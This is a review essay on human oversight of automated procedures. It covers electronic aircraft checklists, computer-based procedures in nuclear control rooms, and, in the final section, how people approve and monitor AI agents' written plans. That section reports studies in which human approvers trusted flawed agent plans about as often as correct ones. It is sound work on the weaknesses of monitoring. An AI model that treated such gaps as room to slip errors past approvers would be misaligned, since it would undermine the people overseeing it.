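Crews have continued to make the Detroit error. In 2008, an MD-82 crashed at Madrid after its crew took off without setting the flaps correctly, and its warning horn also failed to sound. *Give E-Checklists an A+* (Veillette, 2012) describes that accident and a NASA study in which Dismukes and Berman observed crews on 60 airline flights and counted an average of 3.2 checklist errors per flight. The most common error was omitting an item, or putting it off and then forgetting it. Few such errors lead to an accident, so even a display that prevented most of them would prevent an accident only occasionally.

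### Boeing's estimate of accidents prevented

For each of three designs, Boorman's study of 81 accidents multiplied the chance of a checklist error by the chance of preventing the accident.

Boorman gives no figures for individual accidents, but an invented case shows how the designs can differ. Suppose the investigators' report suggests a 0.7 probability that a pilot made a checklist error by confirming a switch he had not moved. A pilot-ticked display would rarely expose this mistake, so its chance of preventing the accident might be 0.1. A sensed item would usually expose it, so its chance might be perhaps 0.8. The accident would then add 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 to the total for the pilot-ticked design and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to the total for the 777 design.

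| Design | Estimated accidents prevented | Share of the 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot-ticked, with no sensed items or link to fault messages | 8.3 | 10% |
| The 777 design | 15.2 | 19% |
| The 777 design with an alert before take-off and landing | 19.5 | 24% |

Sensed items and the link to fault messages nearly double the estimated benefit of a pilot-ticked display. The alert would prevent an estimated 4.3 more accidents by dealing with error 8 alone. The percentages do not apply to airline accidents in general, because the analysts chose these 81 accidents for signs of checklist errors.

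The two Boeing analysts had a close interest in the product. One had trained airline pilots to use the 777 checklist, and the other was an expert in its design. They made their estimates together, so the agreement between them cannot be measured. They sometimes had to work from incomplete accident data.

The true number could also be higher. The keyword searches probably missed some accidents, and the study left out aircraft with three-person flight crews because Boeing had no experience of how such crews would use the display. But the calculation counts only prevented accidents, so it cannot account for any that the electronic checklist might cause, for example because a pilot relied on a false indication. The study also did not compare the checklist with other remedies, such as better training or a more reliable take-off warning, which might have prevented some of the same accidents.

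Other evidence for the design is weaker. In an unpublished Boeing simulator study, crews made 46 per cent fewer errors with the electronic checklist than with paper. Myers and Veillette both repeat the figure, but neither gives the number of crews or describes their tasks. By 2001, about 7,000 pilots had trained on the 777 checklist. Boorman says this experience consistently showed that the checklist prevented errors, though he calls the feedback non-scientific.

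A study by Sharno, Dror and Degani (1998), which Myers summarises, tested how well 20 Boeing 747 crew members found information and calculated aircraft performance. The crew members gave about 1.3 times as many correct answers with electronic material as with paper and responded twice as fast. These tasks are part of using a checklist, but the study did not test whether pilots would notice a misleading display.

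### The NASA experiments

NASA researchers had tested sensed checklists before the 777 entered service. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, had 12 crews from one large airline fly a routine four-flight short-haul trip in a simulator. They compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones. Both electronic versions detected completed items, but one required the crew to acknowledge each item manually, while the other marked it automatically. The researchers found evidence that a checklist that fully duplicates the crew's own monitoring may have a disadvantage.

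In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) used a simulated engine shutdown to compare paper with two types of electronic checklist, and crews who acted from memory with crews who worked from the checklist. They concluded that crews gather less information when the procedure becomes more automatic, either because the pilots have memorised the steps or because they rely on the system state shown by the checklist instead of looking at the system. In either case, a crew may act before examining the evidence.

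The best-known figures come from a secondary account, Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which reports that 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing. The article does not name the study, but its description matches the NASA experiment. It presents the result as an example of automation creating new errors, but does not make clear whether every shutdown was a mistake.

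Judging by the percentages, the groups were probably also very small. If the 12 crews were divided equally among the three checklists, one crew out of four shut down the engine with paper and three out of four did so with automatic sensing. If four of these eight crews would have shut down the engine whichever checklist they had, chance alone would put at least three of them in the automatic group 17 times in 70, or about 24 per cent of the time. The result is a reason to worry about sensed checklists, but it is too weak to show how large the effect is.

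The worry is greatest when the crew has to diagnose the problem. A sensed item can show that the pilot has moved an engine's fuel switch to "off", but not whether that engine needed to be shut down. A full set of green lines shows that the crew has completed the procedure, but a busy pilot may take it to mean the procedure was the right one.

For a simple switch setting, reliance on the sensor may do less harm. In a hypothetical case, a pilot wrongly confirms one setting in 100, and the sensor is wrong once in 1,000 times. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only once in 100,000 times. If the pilot stops looking and trusts the green line, the error rate rises to one in 1,000. That is 100 times the rate with both checks, but still a tenth of the rate with the pilot alone.

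Skitka's laboratory study in *Automation* found a similar mix of gains and losses. Eighty students monitored gauges and a map while tracking a moving target on a computer. Half had an automated aid that reported events and recommended a response. The aid failed to report six of the 100 events and gave a false instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that their gauges were always accurate.

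Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to report, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six false instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted them. Yet they responded correctly to more events overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7, because the aid helped with all the others.

The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they thought that it reported about 81 per cent of events, when it actually reported 94 per cent. They may have relied on it because checking took attention away from the tracking task. This suggests that warning pilots about unreliable sensors may not be enough to make them look at the instruments.

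Professional pilots showed a similar gap between what they believed and what they did. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which a display falsely announced an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of fire. Nearly all the pilots still shut down the engine, although they later said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. This result matters for checklists linked to fault messages, although the trial did not compare checklists. A display with linked checklists automatically brings up the engine-fire checklist, whose title matches the message. The match is no evidence of a fire, because the message and the checklist depend on the same sensor.

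One remedy is to make the pilot look at the equipment before the display marks the item. The design that required manual acknowledgement partly achieved this, though a pilot can press a button without looking. Pilots can also say the actual setting aloud, as Degani and Wiener recommended for paper checklists. Myers cites FAA guidance that crews may still need to call out some items to stay aware of the aircraft's condition.

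### Airbus's failure display and Qantas Flight 32

Airbus's Electronic Centralised Aircraft Monitor (ECAM) displays the name of a failure and the crew's actions together, so the pilots don't have to select a checklist from a queue. If several systems fail, it shows the most urgent failure first. According to Veillette, the A320's display clears items as the crew completes them. This keeps the remaining work short and easy to see, but the pilots can no longer see what they have already done. The 777 leaves completed lines on the screen in green, so the pilots can review them.

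Airlines can edit the Boeing checklists, but Myers says they cannot edit the Airbus ones. On some Airbus aircraft, the electronic procedures are incomplete or do not cover every abnormal situation. The crew then has to move between the screen and a paper handbook, which adds work and makes it easier to lose their place.

Qantas Flight 32 was an extreme test of ECAM. On 4 November 2010, an engine on the Airbus A380 burst a few minutes after the aircraft left Singapore for Sydney. Fragments tore through the wing, damaging wiring, fuel lines and hydraulic systems. ECAM displayed dozens of fault messages, many within the first minute. The crew entered a holding pattern and took about 50 minutes to work through the initial procedures. They later landed safely in Singapore with 469 people on board.

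With ECAM, the crew did not have to look up dozens of checklists in a handbook, and the display kept track of which procedures remained. But it dealt with each failure separately, and the pilots had to work out what the damage meant for the aircraft as a whole. They skipped some fuel transfers that the display called for because they could not be sure that the fuel system was intact. Following every displayed step could have moved fuel into a damaged part of the system.

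The flight is a poor guide to how an ordinary crew would have coped. Five pilots were on the flight deck because two were there for a check of the captain, so some could fly or work through the messages while others considered the wider problem. The aircraft also stayed controllable long enough for them to finish the messages. A crew with the same messages and only a few minutes to land would have needed a much shorter list of actions.

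Myers describes the same weakness in a display on the American B-2 bomber, which gives good information about each warning light but cannot relate several warnings to a larger fault. Boeing combines the steps for related failures into one checklist and suppresses failures that are merely consequences of others. This shortens the list when designers have foreseen the combination. But an engine burst can damage systems that are not normally connected, and designers, like the writers of event-based procedures, cannot list every combination of failures.

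### British guidance and practical obstacles

In Britain, guidance on electronic checklists followed the crash of a Vickers Viscount near Uttoxeter in 1994. Investigators recommended research into the best way to present emergency information, on paper and on screen. The Civil Aviation Authority first published CAP 676, for paper checklists, and then CAP 708, for electronic ones. Nicholls and Leathley (2000), in *Development of Guidance on the Design, Presentation and Use of Electronic Checklists*, explain how their team prepared CAP 708. They held a workshop with pilots and specialists to identify hazards and benefits, reviewed the literature, and watched crews on airline flights and in simulators for the Boeing 777, Airbus A320 and Fokker 100.

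CAP 708 sets out principles and trade-offs more often than a single correct design, because the team could not simply adapt the advice on paper checklists. Researchers can compare two typefaces quite easily, but it is harder to decide how a pilot should return to an earlier item, whether the display should delete completed items, or how much of the reason for an action it should show. The answers depend on the rest of the flight deck and on the crew's training and workload. This approach is sensible given how little had been tested, but it leaves much of the judgement to each airline.

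The team also extended the guidance to normal checklists, although the investigators had asked only about emergencies. If pilots use paper on every routine flight and a screen only in an emergency, they must use the less familiar system when they are under the most stress. Putting both kinds of checklist on the screen lets them practise on every flight. The paper and electronic versions also need to be compatible, because the crew may have to return to paper if the display fails. Myers notes that the FAA requires aircraft with electronic checklists to carry paper ones too.

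Some pilots still preferred paper for practical reasons. Veillette found that on some aircraft the checklist took up much of a small screen that pilots wanted for terrain, traffic or the planned route. Other pilots were not allowed to use the manufacturer's electronic checklist because it differed from the one approved for their airline. Operators also complained that electronic checklists were difficult to update. Boeing had tried to avoid that problem on the 777. *Design of the Electronic Checklist on the Boeing 777 Flight Deck* (1995) describes the aircraft's electronic checklist as the first that airlines could modify themselves. Being able to modify the checklist helps only if the airline checks its changes carefully, because a mistake will appear on every aircraft that uses the file.

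### An automated checklist from Delft

An aircraft that can sense the position of a switch could in principle move the switch too. Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*, tested this idea at Delft University of Technology. The pilot starts the automation by pressing a button and can stop it at any time. The automation works through the sensed items, calculations and timed waits, while a progress bar shows how much remains. The pilot still handles steps without sensors, steps that both pilots must confirm, switches with a protective guard, and actions that cannot be reversed in flight.

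The designers also made the main list much shorter by removing the automated steps, which left mostly the notes and actions that needed the pilot's attention. In the test, the automation took half a second for each switch.

Twelve airline pilots took part in the final comparison, six with a copy of the Boeing 787 checklist and six with the automated one. Each handled an electrical failure and a hydraulic leak in a touchscreen simulator of a Boeing 737 while answering radio calls, but did not have to fly the aircraft. The electrical failure was the harder test because it produced 12 checklists within about four seconds.

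| Median result | Electrical, 787 checklist | Electrical, automated | Hydraulic, 787 checklist | Hydraulic, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent on the checklists | 729 | 501 | 322 | 187 |
| Seconds to choose an airport | 475 | 233 | 329 | 158 |
| Mental effort (0 to 150) | 37.5 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 |
| Situation awareness score | 18.5 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 16.5 |

Pilots using the automated design spent 31 per cent less time on the checklists for the electrical failure and 42 per cent less for the hydraulic leak, and they chose an airport in about half the time. Linskens and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant, but their p-values, between 0.033 and 0.046, match a one-sided test, which looks for a change in one direction only. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-values, and none would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. The time savings are plausible,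 since a machine can move switches faster than a person, but six pilots per group are too few to establish their size.

Mental effort did not fall, although the researchers had expected it to. Situation awareness scores were lower with automation in both scenarios. The differences were not significant, but such a small experiment could easily miss a real loss. All the pilots said they wanted more feedback about what the automation had done, which also suggests a loss of awareness.

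Faster decisions were not necessarily better. The pilots faced an electrical failure, and the nearest airport offered only one type of approach, which some airlines no longer allow with that failure. None of the 12 pilots, with either checklist, considered whether they were still authorised to fly it.

The researchers did not measure accuracy, since both designs would show a checklist as complete only after its steps were done correctly or overridden. They also did not study complacency, so the experiment could not show whether a pilot would notice the automation moving the wrong switch. The automated design could make such an error especially hard to notice because it hid completed steps. The full checklist was available behind a button, but a pilot who had no reason to suspect a mistake might never open it.

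## Computer-based procedures in nuclear control rooms

A computer-based procedure is a control-room procedure shown on a screen. The simplest kind shows the same words as the paper version. More advanced ones fetch readings from the plant's instruments, determine whether a condition is met, or operate equipment on command. Pilots in the Delft experiment finished sooner when a machine moved the switches, but they wanted to know more about what it had done. Nuclear crews face a similar trade-off, but their procedures are longer and crew members are supposed to check one another.

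Computer-based procedures are attractive partly because they give crews less paper to handle. According to NRC's *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA II)* (1995), finding the right procedure in the paper manual was slow, and operators who took pages out of the binder could mix them up or lose them. American event reports cited procedural problems as a contributing factor about 69 per cent of the time. *A Comparison of Three Types of Computer-Based Procedures* (Hall, Boring and colleagues, 2023) adds that many plants are upgrading their control systems anyway, because replacement parts for the old ones are becoming hard to find.

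### Three levels of computer support

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) each divide computer-based procedures into three levels. *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes the EPRI scheme, and Hall and colleagues use the IEEE scheme.

| Level | What the computer does | EPRI name | IEEE name |
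|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows the text, often with links between procedures | Electronic procedure | Type I |
| 2 | Adds live readings and may evaluate conditions | Computer-based procedure | Type II |
| 3 | Carries out a series of steps on command | Computer-based procedure with procedure-based automation | Type III |

The two schemes divide the levels slightly differently. An IEEE Type II procedure can link to the plant's controls, but the controls belong to a separate system. EPRI's middle level may include controls on the procedure page itself. A page with a button that opens a single valve could therefore belong to the middle level in EPRI's scheme and the top level in IEEE's. The middle level also covers a wide range, from displays that only fetch the readings to displays that also answer the question in the step.

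An invented step shows how the operator's job changes: "IF the tank level is below 20 per cent AND pump A is running, THEN open valve 3." At level 1, the screen only displays the step. The operator finds the tank level on one meter and the pump's status on another, decides whether both conditions are true, opens the valve at the panel and marks the step as done.

At level 2, the screen shows "tank level 17 per cent" and "pump A running" beside the step and marks the condition as true. The operator no longer has to find the meters or combine the answers, but he still has to judge whether 17 per cent is believable, open the valve and confirm that it has opened.

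At level 3, the operator presses a button, and the computer opens the valve and goes on to the next few steps. The operator needs to check beforehand that the action suits the state of the plant, and afterwards that water is flowing into the tank.

Suppose the level sensor sticks at 35 per cent while the tank drains. At level 1, the operator will probably read the wrong value, but while looking for the meter he may notice that the pump's inlet pressure is falling. At level 2, the screen shows that the condition is false, and he moves on. At level 3, the computer leaves the valve shut and continues, so he would have to notice that the valve had not opened.

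Computers are especially useful for continuing steps, such as restarting the coolant pumps once the water is far enough below boiling. A computer can monitor the water's margin below boiling and alert the crew when it recovers to the required limit. It can also track the crew's place in several procedures at once.

### COPMA-II and paper

Researchers at the Halden Reactor Project built COPMA, the Computerized Procedure Manual. In an early trial there, operators worked more slowly with COPMA than with paper procedures. The researchers suggested that some teams were unusually cautious and kept checking values the computer was already monitoring.

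The second version, COPMA-II, displays a list of procedures, the text of the current one and a flowchart of its steps. Finished instructions appear in yellow, the current instruction in red and later ones in blue. The system can also monitor chosen readings and send commands to equipment.

North Carolina State University tested COPMA-II for the NRC with 16 licensed operators, in eight teams of two. The teams controlled a one-ninth scale model of a pressurised-water plant, heated by electricity instead of nuclear fuel. Each team first raised and lowered the plant's power using both paper procedures and COPMA-II. It then handled two accidents, a small loss of coolant and a broken steam generator tube, using paper for one and COPMA-II for the other.

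| Measure | Normal power changes | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | No significant difference | About half as many with COPMA-II |
| Time to start responding | No significant difference | 297 seconds with COPMA-II, 209 with paper |
| Time to complete the response | No significant difference | No significant difference overall |

The halving of errors may overstate the benefit of COPMA-II, because the researchers counted any departure from the shortest correct sequence of actions as an error. Such departures included looking ahead in the procedure, which several operators said COPMA-II did not let them do as they could on paper. Experienced operators may look ahead to prepare for the next steps, so some of these "errors" may have been useful. The error counts from the Kuosheng trial, which also favoured the computer, have the same weakness.

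The benefit of COPMA-II was significant only for the loss-of-coolant accident, and only three of the eight teams made clearly fewer errors with it. Each team handled each accident only once, so the loss-of-coolant comparison was between four teams using paper and four others using COPMA-II. A few unusually careful teams in the COPMA-II group could have produced much of the difference. The researchers recommended that future studies use at least 20 to 30 operators.

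In the accidents, teams took 43 per cent longer to start responding when they used COPMA-II. Operators complained that the buttons were too small, that the procedures loaded slowly and that they had to enlarge the text window before starting. The researchers doubted that the buttons and slow loading caused the delay, because these would have delayed the later steps as well.

Lack of practice may also have contributed. The teams had one hour of demonstration and one hour of practice with COPMA-II, while the paper procedures closely resembled those at their own plant. The teams did not learn to use COPMA-II's more advanced features. The trial therefore mainly tested putting the text and a flowchart on a screen, and provides little evidence about live readings or automatic actions.

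In the normal power changes, the operators rated their own performance at 70 out of 100 with COPMA-II and 51 with paper, although the number of errors did not differ significantly. Several operators were enthusiastic about having the system in their own control rooms.

### Better performance with less awareness

Qing and colleagues compared paper procedures with computer-based procedures at levels 1 and 2. Twenty students of nuclear engineering and related subjects each dealt with a simulated broken steam generator tube three times, once with each kind of procedure, in random order. They worked alone and had never operated a plant, but they received three hours of training and did at least three practice runs. The level 2 version automatically displayed the readings and equipment needed for each step.

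Once in each run, Qing and colleagues froze the screens for three minutes and asked the student about the plant. The questions tested what the student had noticed, understood or expected to happen next. They scored situation awareness by the rate of correct answers.

| Change compared with paper, in points out of 100 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing what was happening | −9.4 | −18.8 |
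| Predicting what would happen | −4.4 (not significant) | −18.1 |
| Overall situation awareness | −5.3 (not significant) | −16.5 |
| Performance score | +6.6 | +21.9 |

Understanding did not differ significantly between the three versions, perhaps because it depended on knowledge the students already had. The researchers do not explain how they calculated the performance score.

Performance could plausibly improve while awareness declined. With paper procedures, students had to search several screens for each reading and saw other parts of the plant along the way. The level 2 version put the necessary information in one place, so students had less reason to look elsewhere. This helps as long as the procedure suits the accident, but it gives the operator less information for recognising when it does not.

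Workload fell at each level, but the thinking may not have become easier. When the researchers analysed the six parts of the workload questionnaire separately, only physical demand differed significantly. The computer may mainly have saved the students some searching and clicking.

### A possible advantage for the middle level

Hall and colleagues tested all three IEEE types on Rancor, a simplified plant simulator. Most of the 27 participants were interns at Idaho National Laboratory, and 19 had no experience of nuclear operations. The researchers randomly assigned ten people to Type I, eight to Type II and nine to Type III. Participants watched a training video and had three minutes to practise each task. They then made three attempts to start the reactor and three to diagnose a loss of feedwater and shut the reactor down.

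| Mean result | Type I | Type II | Type III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue earned during start-up | $35,072 | $124,141 | $85,608 |
| Actions after loss of feedwater | 54.3 | 39.4 | 33.9 |
| Workload rating (10-point scale) | 5.78 | 5.08 | 4.67 |
| Situation awareness rating | 5.57 | 6.14 | 5.23 |

People using Type II procedures, which have live readings and step logic but no built-in controls, earned the most revenue during start-up and had the fewest reactor trips. Hall and colleagues suggest that Type II may be the "sweet spot". They propose that too much automation reduces awareness, while too little leaves the operator with too much work.

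The evidence for the first half of that explanation is weak. Revenue differed significantly between Types I and II, but not between Types II and III. Overall situation awareness did not differ significantly among the three types, although Type II scored higher than Type III for start-up. The trip results appear to come from participants' own yes-or-no answers. The aim of the loss-of-feedwater task was to shut the reactor down, so a trip in that task was not clearly a failure.

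The statistical analysis may also have made the results look more certain than they were. The eight Type II participants made 24 start-up attempts between them, and the researchers analysed these as 24 separate results. Attempts by the same person tend to be similar, so 24 attempts by eight people provide less information than 24 attempts by 24 people. Hall and colleagues call their findings preliminary and recommend larger tests with real operators.

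Their result also appears to conflict with that of Qing and colleagues, who found that awareness was lowest at level 2. But Qing and colleagues asked questions with right and wrong answers, while Hall and colleagues asked people to rate their own attention and understanding. A person who feels in control may still have missed a reading on another screen. Qing and colleagues also did not test level 3, so their study cannot show whether awareness would have fallen further.

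### A handheld procedure for field operators

Field operators, who work on equipment outside the control room, must find the right pump or valve before they can act on it. In *Evaluation of Revised Computer-Based Procedure System Prototype*, Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Fikstad (2013) tested a procedure on an iPod with nine field operators and one training manager from a nuclear plant. Each carried out the same task twice in a training facility, once with the iPod and once with paper. The iPod marked the current step, greyed out steps that did not apply and required users to scan a barcode on the equipment.

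The task took 40 per cent longer with the iPod than with paper, averaging 1,724 seconds compared with 1,231. Operators left fewer mistakes uncorrected with the iPod, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers report a p-value of 0.068 and call the result marginally significant, but their test statistic, Z = −1.28, corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.20.

The barcode could help operators catch one common mistake. Operators had to check the water level in a tank, but many read it from a controller they rarely used. The controller was displaying its set point, the level it was meant to maintain, instead of the actual level. The iPod warned operators who scanned the controller that they had the wrong component. The crew at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake with the relief valve's indicator light.

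The scan confirms that the operator is at the right equipment, but he can still misread a gauge or turn a switch the wrong way. One participant accidentally marked a step as complete, but noticed immediately and went back to do it. Several said scanning sometimes seemed to become the task itself. Another compared the procedure to a cookbook and thought he might stay more engaged if he had to work out for himself which conditions applied.

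Participants gave practical reasons for allowing exceptions to barcode scanning. Some steps must follow one another too quickly for the operator to scan each component. In a radiation area, it may be safer to identify a component from a distance. Whoever prepares the electronic procedure therefore needs to walk through the task at the real equipment, as with a paper procedure, and decide where a scan makes sense.

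### Asking permission or waiting for an objection

At level 3, the designer has to decide when the computer needs the operator's permission. In operation by consent, it acts only when the operator tells it to. In operation by exception, it proceeds unless particular circumstances arise, but the operator still approves critical decisions and can intervene.

*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) compared the two arrangements. Students with no operating experience each tried both, working individually in a simulated pressurised-water plant with steps derived from an EOP.

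| Mean result | By consent | By exception |
|---|---|---|
| Overall workload (0 to 100) | 22.2 | 25.4 |
| Time pressure (0 to 100) | 19.1 | 28.1 |
| Seconds to respond to a secondary task | 12.5 | 10.1 |
| Accuracy on the secondary task | 59% | 65% |

Only the differences in time pressure and response time were significant. Under operation by exception, students had fewer approvals to give, which may have left them more attention for the secondary task. But the computer also set the pace, so students had less control over the time available to check an action. That would explain why faster responses came with greater time pressure, although the experiment did not test this directly.

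The effect also depended on the type of task. Students gave slightly higher workload ratings under operation by exception when checking a reading or carrying out a response, but not when detecting changes. An operator watching for changes has to keep looking under any arrangement, so permission to proceed may make less difference.

*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, reports two simulator experiments on automated emergency procedures. The first is so similar to the study by Schreck and colleagues that the two reports may describe the same data. Like Schreck and colleagues, Watkins and colleagues conclude that more automation does not consistently reduce workload. Participants who expected automation to be perfect had a higher workload and more variable performance, so training may need to address what operators expect from the computer as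 well as how to use it.

### How the crew's work changes

With a paper procedure, the supervisor asks for a reading, and an operator finds it and reports back. If the procedure screen shows live data, the supervisor can read the value without asking. This saves time and avoids errors in speaking and listening. But the operator also used the question to follow which step the supervisor had reached, and had to look at the relevant instruments to answer it. An operator asked to check the tank level might see that another reading looked wrong and mention it.

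Schreck and colleagues give an idea of how much communication can disappear. They compared students who worked alone with an automated procedure with students in an earlier experiment who had done similar, but not identical, tasks in crews of three without automation. On a scale from 0 to 100, the demand of processing speech averaged 10 for the students working alone and 70 for those in crews. Overall workload averaged 22 for those working alone and 31 for those in crews. Much of the difference reflects working without colleagues, so the comparison cannot show how automation would affect a real crew.

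A crew that stops exchanging readings needs another way to check the supervisor's work. Operators could monitor the important readings independently while the supervisor announces each new step and decision. Otherwise, the supervisor could follow the computer into the wrong branch of the procedure while the operators correctly carry out the resulting orders.

Software can also replace a colleague's check. Oxstrand and colleagues note that independent verification often takes at least two people, and they hoped to build some of these checks into the procedure. A barcode scan works well for confirming that the operator has the right pump. It is less useful for checking whether he should stop the pump at all, because the scanner only matches the pump to the instruction, whereas a colleague can object to the instruction itself.

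The order in which the operator and computer answer a question also matters. In the French N4 design, the operator answered first, so the crew could compare the computer's answer with their own. If the computer displays its answer first, the operator may just agree with it. Depending on this order, a second-level procedure could therefore add or remove an independent check, even with the same live data.

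### Tests in which the computer is right

These experiments disagree about speed partly because the participants had different experience. The licensed operators who tried COPMA-II already knew how to use paper procedures, and the plant employees who tried the iPod had used them for years. Both groups were slower in at least part of the task with the new system. The students in Qing and colleagues' experiment had practised all three versions and had no long experience of paper, and they performed better with computer support. Longer training might remove some of the delays, but once operators were used to the screen, they might also start looking ahead or bypassing steps.

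The Rancor simulator can fit all its displays on one screen, while Watkins and colleagues cite a figure of more than 8,000 displays and controls in a typical control room. In a real control room, a procedure that gathers the right readings could save much more searching, but an operator who looks only at the procedure might also miss much more. A simplified simulator may underestimate both effects.

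More seriously, none of the reports on COPMA-II, the student trial by Qing and colleagues, the Rancor experiment or the iPod describes a test in which the researchers deliberately made the computer's reading or advice wrong. They therefore provide little evidence about whether an operator would catch such an error or follow it, as students often did in Skitka's experiment.

The computer can be wrong even when its sensors work. Someone has to link "tank level" in the procedure to a particular instrument, and if they choose the neighbouring tank's instrument, the screen will show a believable number for the wrong tank. An engineer may also change a limit in the paper procedure but forget to change it in the software. The operators at Crystal River could work around mismatched equipment names, but software would keep using a wrong link until someone corrected it.

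Researchers could test this by adding one false evaluation to a simulator run, which would require far fewer runs than waiting for a rare error to happen naturally. But even if 20 crews in a small trial each faced one false evaluation and all noticed it, the true chance of missing it could still be up to about 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The false evaluation would also have to be believable, since an obviously impossible value would mainly test basic alertness.

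### Review guidance and adaptive procedures

The COPMA-II researchers had few guidelines for designing or reviewing a computer-based procedure. In 2000, O'Hara and colleagues published review guidance for the NRC as NUREG/CR-6634. It covers how the computer displays steps, how it monitors the plant and the operator, how operators move between procedures, and backup procedures for when the computer fails. O'Hara's team left some aspects of these systems for further research because they found too little evidence to write guidance.

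Evidence is still scarce. Watkins and colleagues acknowledge that much of the NRC's human factors guidance rests on operating experience and research in other fields, such as aviation and defence, and that only a limited amount comes from experiments in a nuclear setting. The agency's reviewers look for a design that keeps operators vigilant and their workload neither too high nor too low. The experiment by Qing and colleagues shows why reviewers need to consider both vigilance and workload.

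A procedure is even harder to review when it changes with the situation. The iPod procedure was a simple example. Before starting, the operator answered questions about the task, and the software greyed out steps that did not apply. All ten participants preferred this to a fixed paper procedure because they did not have to pick out the relevant steps in the field. However, one wrong answer at the start could disable steps that the operator needed later.

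The designers provided an icon that showed which decision had disabled a step, so the operator could find the mistake. However, participants also suggested hiding the disabled steps unless someone asked to see them. This would make the screen easier to read, but the operator would have fewer signs that something was wrong. One compromise would be to hide the steps but keep a line such as "6 steps omitted because pump B is in use". An operator who knew that pump B had stopped could then see that the procedure no longer matched the state of the plant.

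Other designers are working on adaptive systems, which shift tasks between the operator and the computer as the situation changes. Users have responded well to early prototypes but, as with COPMA-II, their approval does not show that they make fewer errors. Unlike a fixed procedure, an adaptive system also requires the operator to know which tasks are currently his. If the computer takes over a check during a busy period and later hands it back, the operator could miss the message and leave the check undone. A simulator trial would need to include such a handover, preferably while the operator is busy with something else.

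## Presenting AI plans to approvers and monitors

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through other software, such as a web browser or a company's database. Many agents write a plan before they act. An approver reads the plan and decides whether the agent may go ahead, and a monitor watches the work and can stop or correct it. One person often does both jobs. Approvers and monitors depend on written steps, as control-room crews and pilots do, but they use the steps to check the agent's work rather than to carry out the steps themselves.

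### How an AI plan differs from an emergency procedure

Specialists write an emergency procedure over months, colleagues verify and validate it, and crews practise it before they need it. A crew can therefore reasonably presume that the procedure is right. An agent writes a plan in seconds for one occasion, and the approver is usually the first person to read it, so the approver has to check whether the plan is right.

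The reader of an AI plan also doesn't carry it out. Many of the errors that procedure formats are meant to prevent are errors of execution, such as skipping a line or moving the wrong switch. An agent can make similar errors, but formatting the plan more clearly for the human reader won't prevent them. The reader can still misread a condition, believe that something is done when it isn't, or let an unsuitable plan go ahead. Evidence about crews therefore doesn't apply directly to approvers and monitors, and each use of it needs an argument based on what the two kinds of reader have in common.

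Approvers have one advantage, because they have often requested the work themselves and start out knowing what they want. But *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people often changed their idea of a correct result as they watched an agent work.

### How well people judge AI plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working on six simulated everyday tasks. For each task, an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, wrote a plan as a numbered list. Three plans were correct and three were flawed. About half the participants could edit the plans. Among both those who could and those who couldn't, about half could check and change the agent's actions one by one. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result.

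The trust figures in the table below combine the published averages of the two groups that could not edit. The last two columns show how often the agent succeeded when nobody checked its actions.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, no editing | Correct result, editing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 10% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 66% |
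| Book a repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 36% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 95% | 75% |
| Book flights | Correct | 86% | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip | Correct | 81% | 6% | 3% |

Overall, these participants trusted 87 per cent of both the flawed plans and the correct ones. The currency plan, for example, put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it missed a transaction. Most participants trusted this plan even though they had learned the rule in a tutorial.

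The credit-card plan was flawed but usually worked, so trusting a flawed plan was not always a mistake. In the trip task, the plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Across the experiment, 235 of 717 high-quality plans led to a wrong result, so even an approver who judged every plan correctly would have approved many runs that failed.

Editing made a significant difference in only two tasks, improving results with the currency plan and worsening them with the alarm plan. If an approver's plans were a mixture of these two kinds, editing would gain 10 percentage points on those like the currency plan and lose 20 on those like the alarm plan. It would improve results overall only if more than two-thirds of the plans were like the currency plan. The participants were online workers with small bonuses at stake, so specialists reviewing their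 own systems might do better.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried to make reviewers think harder by using cognitive forcing functions, which are prompts that people have to answer before they can continue. The 214 participants reviewed AI plans for five writing tasks and the drafts based on them. Three plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps.

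One group had to identify an assumption behind a step. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both prompts, and a fourth had no prompt and just clicked "Proceed". The assumptions group accepted the fewest flawed outputs and the what-if group accepted the most. The difference between those two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no prompt. Participants still thought the what-if prompt was more helpful.

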